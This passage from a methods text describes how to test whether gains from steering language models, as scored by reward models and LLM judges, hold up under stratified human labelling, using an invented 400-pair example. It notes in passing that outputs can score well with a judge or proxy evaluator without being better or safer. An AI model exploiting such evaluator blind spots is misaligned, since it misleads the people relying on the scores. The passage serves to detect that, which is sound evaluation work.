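Controlled edits take little human work, because a language model can make thousands of them and people need to check only a sample to confirm that the edits changed what they were supposed to. They can expose biases that several reward models share, as the edited faces and matched portraits described earlier did. But they test only for faults that someone already suspects, such as higher scores for lists, length or confident wording.

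### Estimating the real gain from a small sample

A few hundred human labels can show what kinds of errors an evaluator makes. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares a language-model judge's safety classifications of 500 outputs with human labels. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. The paper concludes that the judge's figures are upper bounds on the true rate of unsafe outputs. That is reasonable for outputs like these, but a method that only shortened refusals could lower the judge's figure without making the model safer.

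To estimate how much of a measured gain is real, researchers need labels from outputs on which the two evaluators agree as well as those on which they disagree. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Generate one steered and one unsteered output for each of several thousand new prompts, and score them all with both evaluators.
2. Sort the pairs into four groups according to whether both evaluators, only the proxy, only the held-out evaluator or neither gave the steered output the higher score.
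3. Draw pairs at random from every group and have blind raters choose the better output. Use an exact test or an assay instead if there is one.
4. Calculate how often the steered output won in each group, and weight the results by each group's share of all the pairs.
5. Compare this win rate with the one that the held-out evaluator predicts.

For a calibrated Bradley–Terry model, the prediction in the last step is the average of the win probabilities implied by the score differences. Counting every higher score as a certain win would exaggerate the prediction. The table gives an invented example with 400 labelled pairs.

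| Steered output scored higher by | Share of all pairs | Predicted win rate (held-out evaluator) | Pairs labelled | Steered output won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators | 60% | 80% | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Proxy only | 20% | 40% | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| Held-out evaluator only | 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Neither | 15% | 30% | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The estimated win rate across all pairs is

$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.35 + 0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.565$$

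With the same weights, the held-out evaluator's predicted win rate is 63.5%, a lead of 13.5 points over an even split. The raters found a lead of 6.5 points, about 48% of the predicted gain.

The sample also determines how precise this estimate is. If $W_g$ is a group's share of all pairs, $p_g$ its measured win rate and $n_g$ the number of labelled pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}} \approx 0.024$$

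The 95% margin is about 4.7 points, so the true lead is likely between 1.8 and 11.2 points, or 13% to 83% of the predicted lead. With 400 labels, the researchers can conclude that steering helped and that the held-out evaluator's prediction was too high, but not precisely by how much. Four times as many labels would halve the margin.

In this example, six of the seven points of overstatement came from pairs on which both evaluators preferred the steered output. If the researchers had used the whole budget on disagreements, which look more informative, they would have found win rates of 35% and 60% where the held-out evaluator predicted 40% and 60%, and concluded that it was nearly right.

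Some of the overstatement may occur because the held-out evaluator is overconfident about all outputs, not just steered ones. For example, it might predict an 80% chance that raters will prefer an output when they prefer such outputs 70% of the time. Researchers can check this by having raters compare pairs of unsteered outputs with similar score differences. If the predictions are accurate for those pairs, steering has probably produced outputs that the evaluator overrates.

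The raters may also have overlooked errors that both evaluators missed. Experts with plenty of time and access to sources should therefore review some of the steered outputs that both evaluators preferred. If the experts reject many outputs that the ordinary raters accepted, even the 48% is too high.
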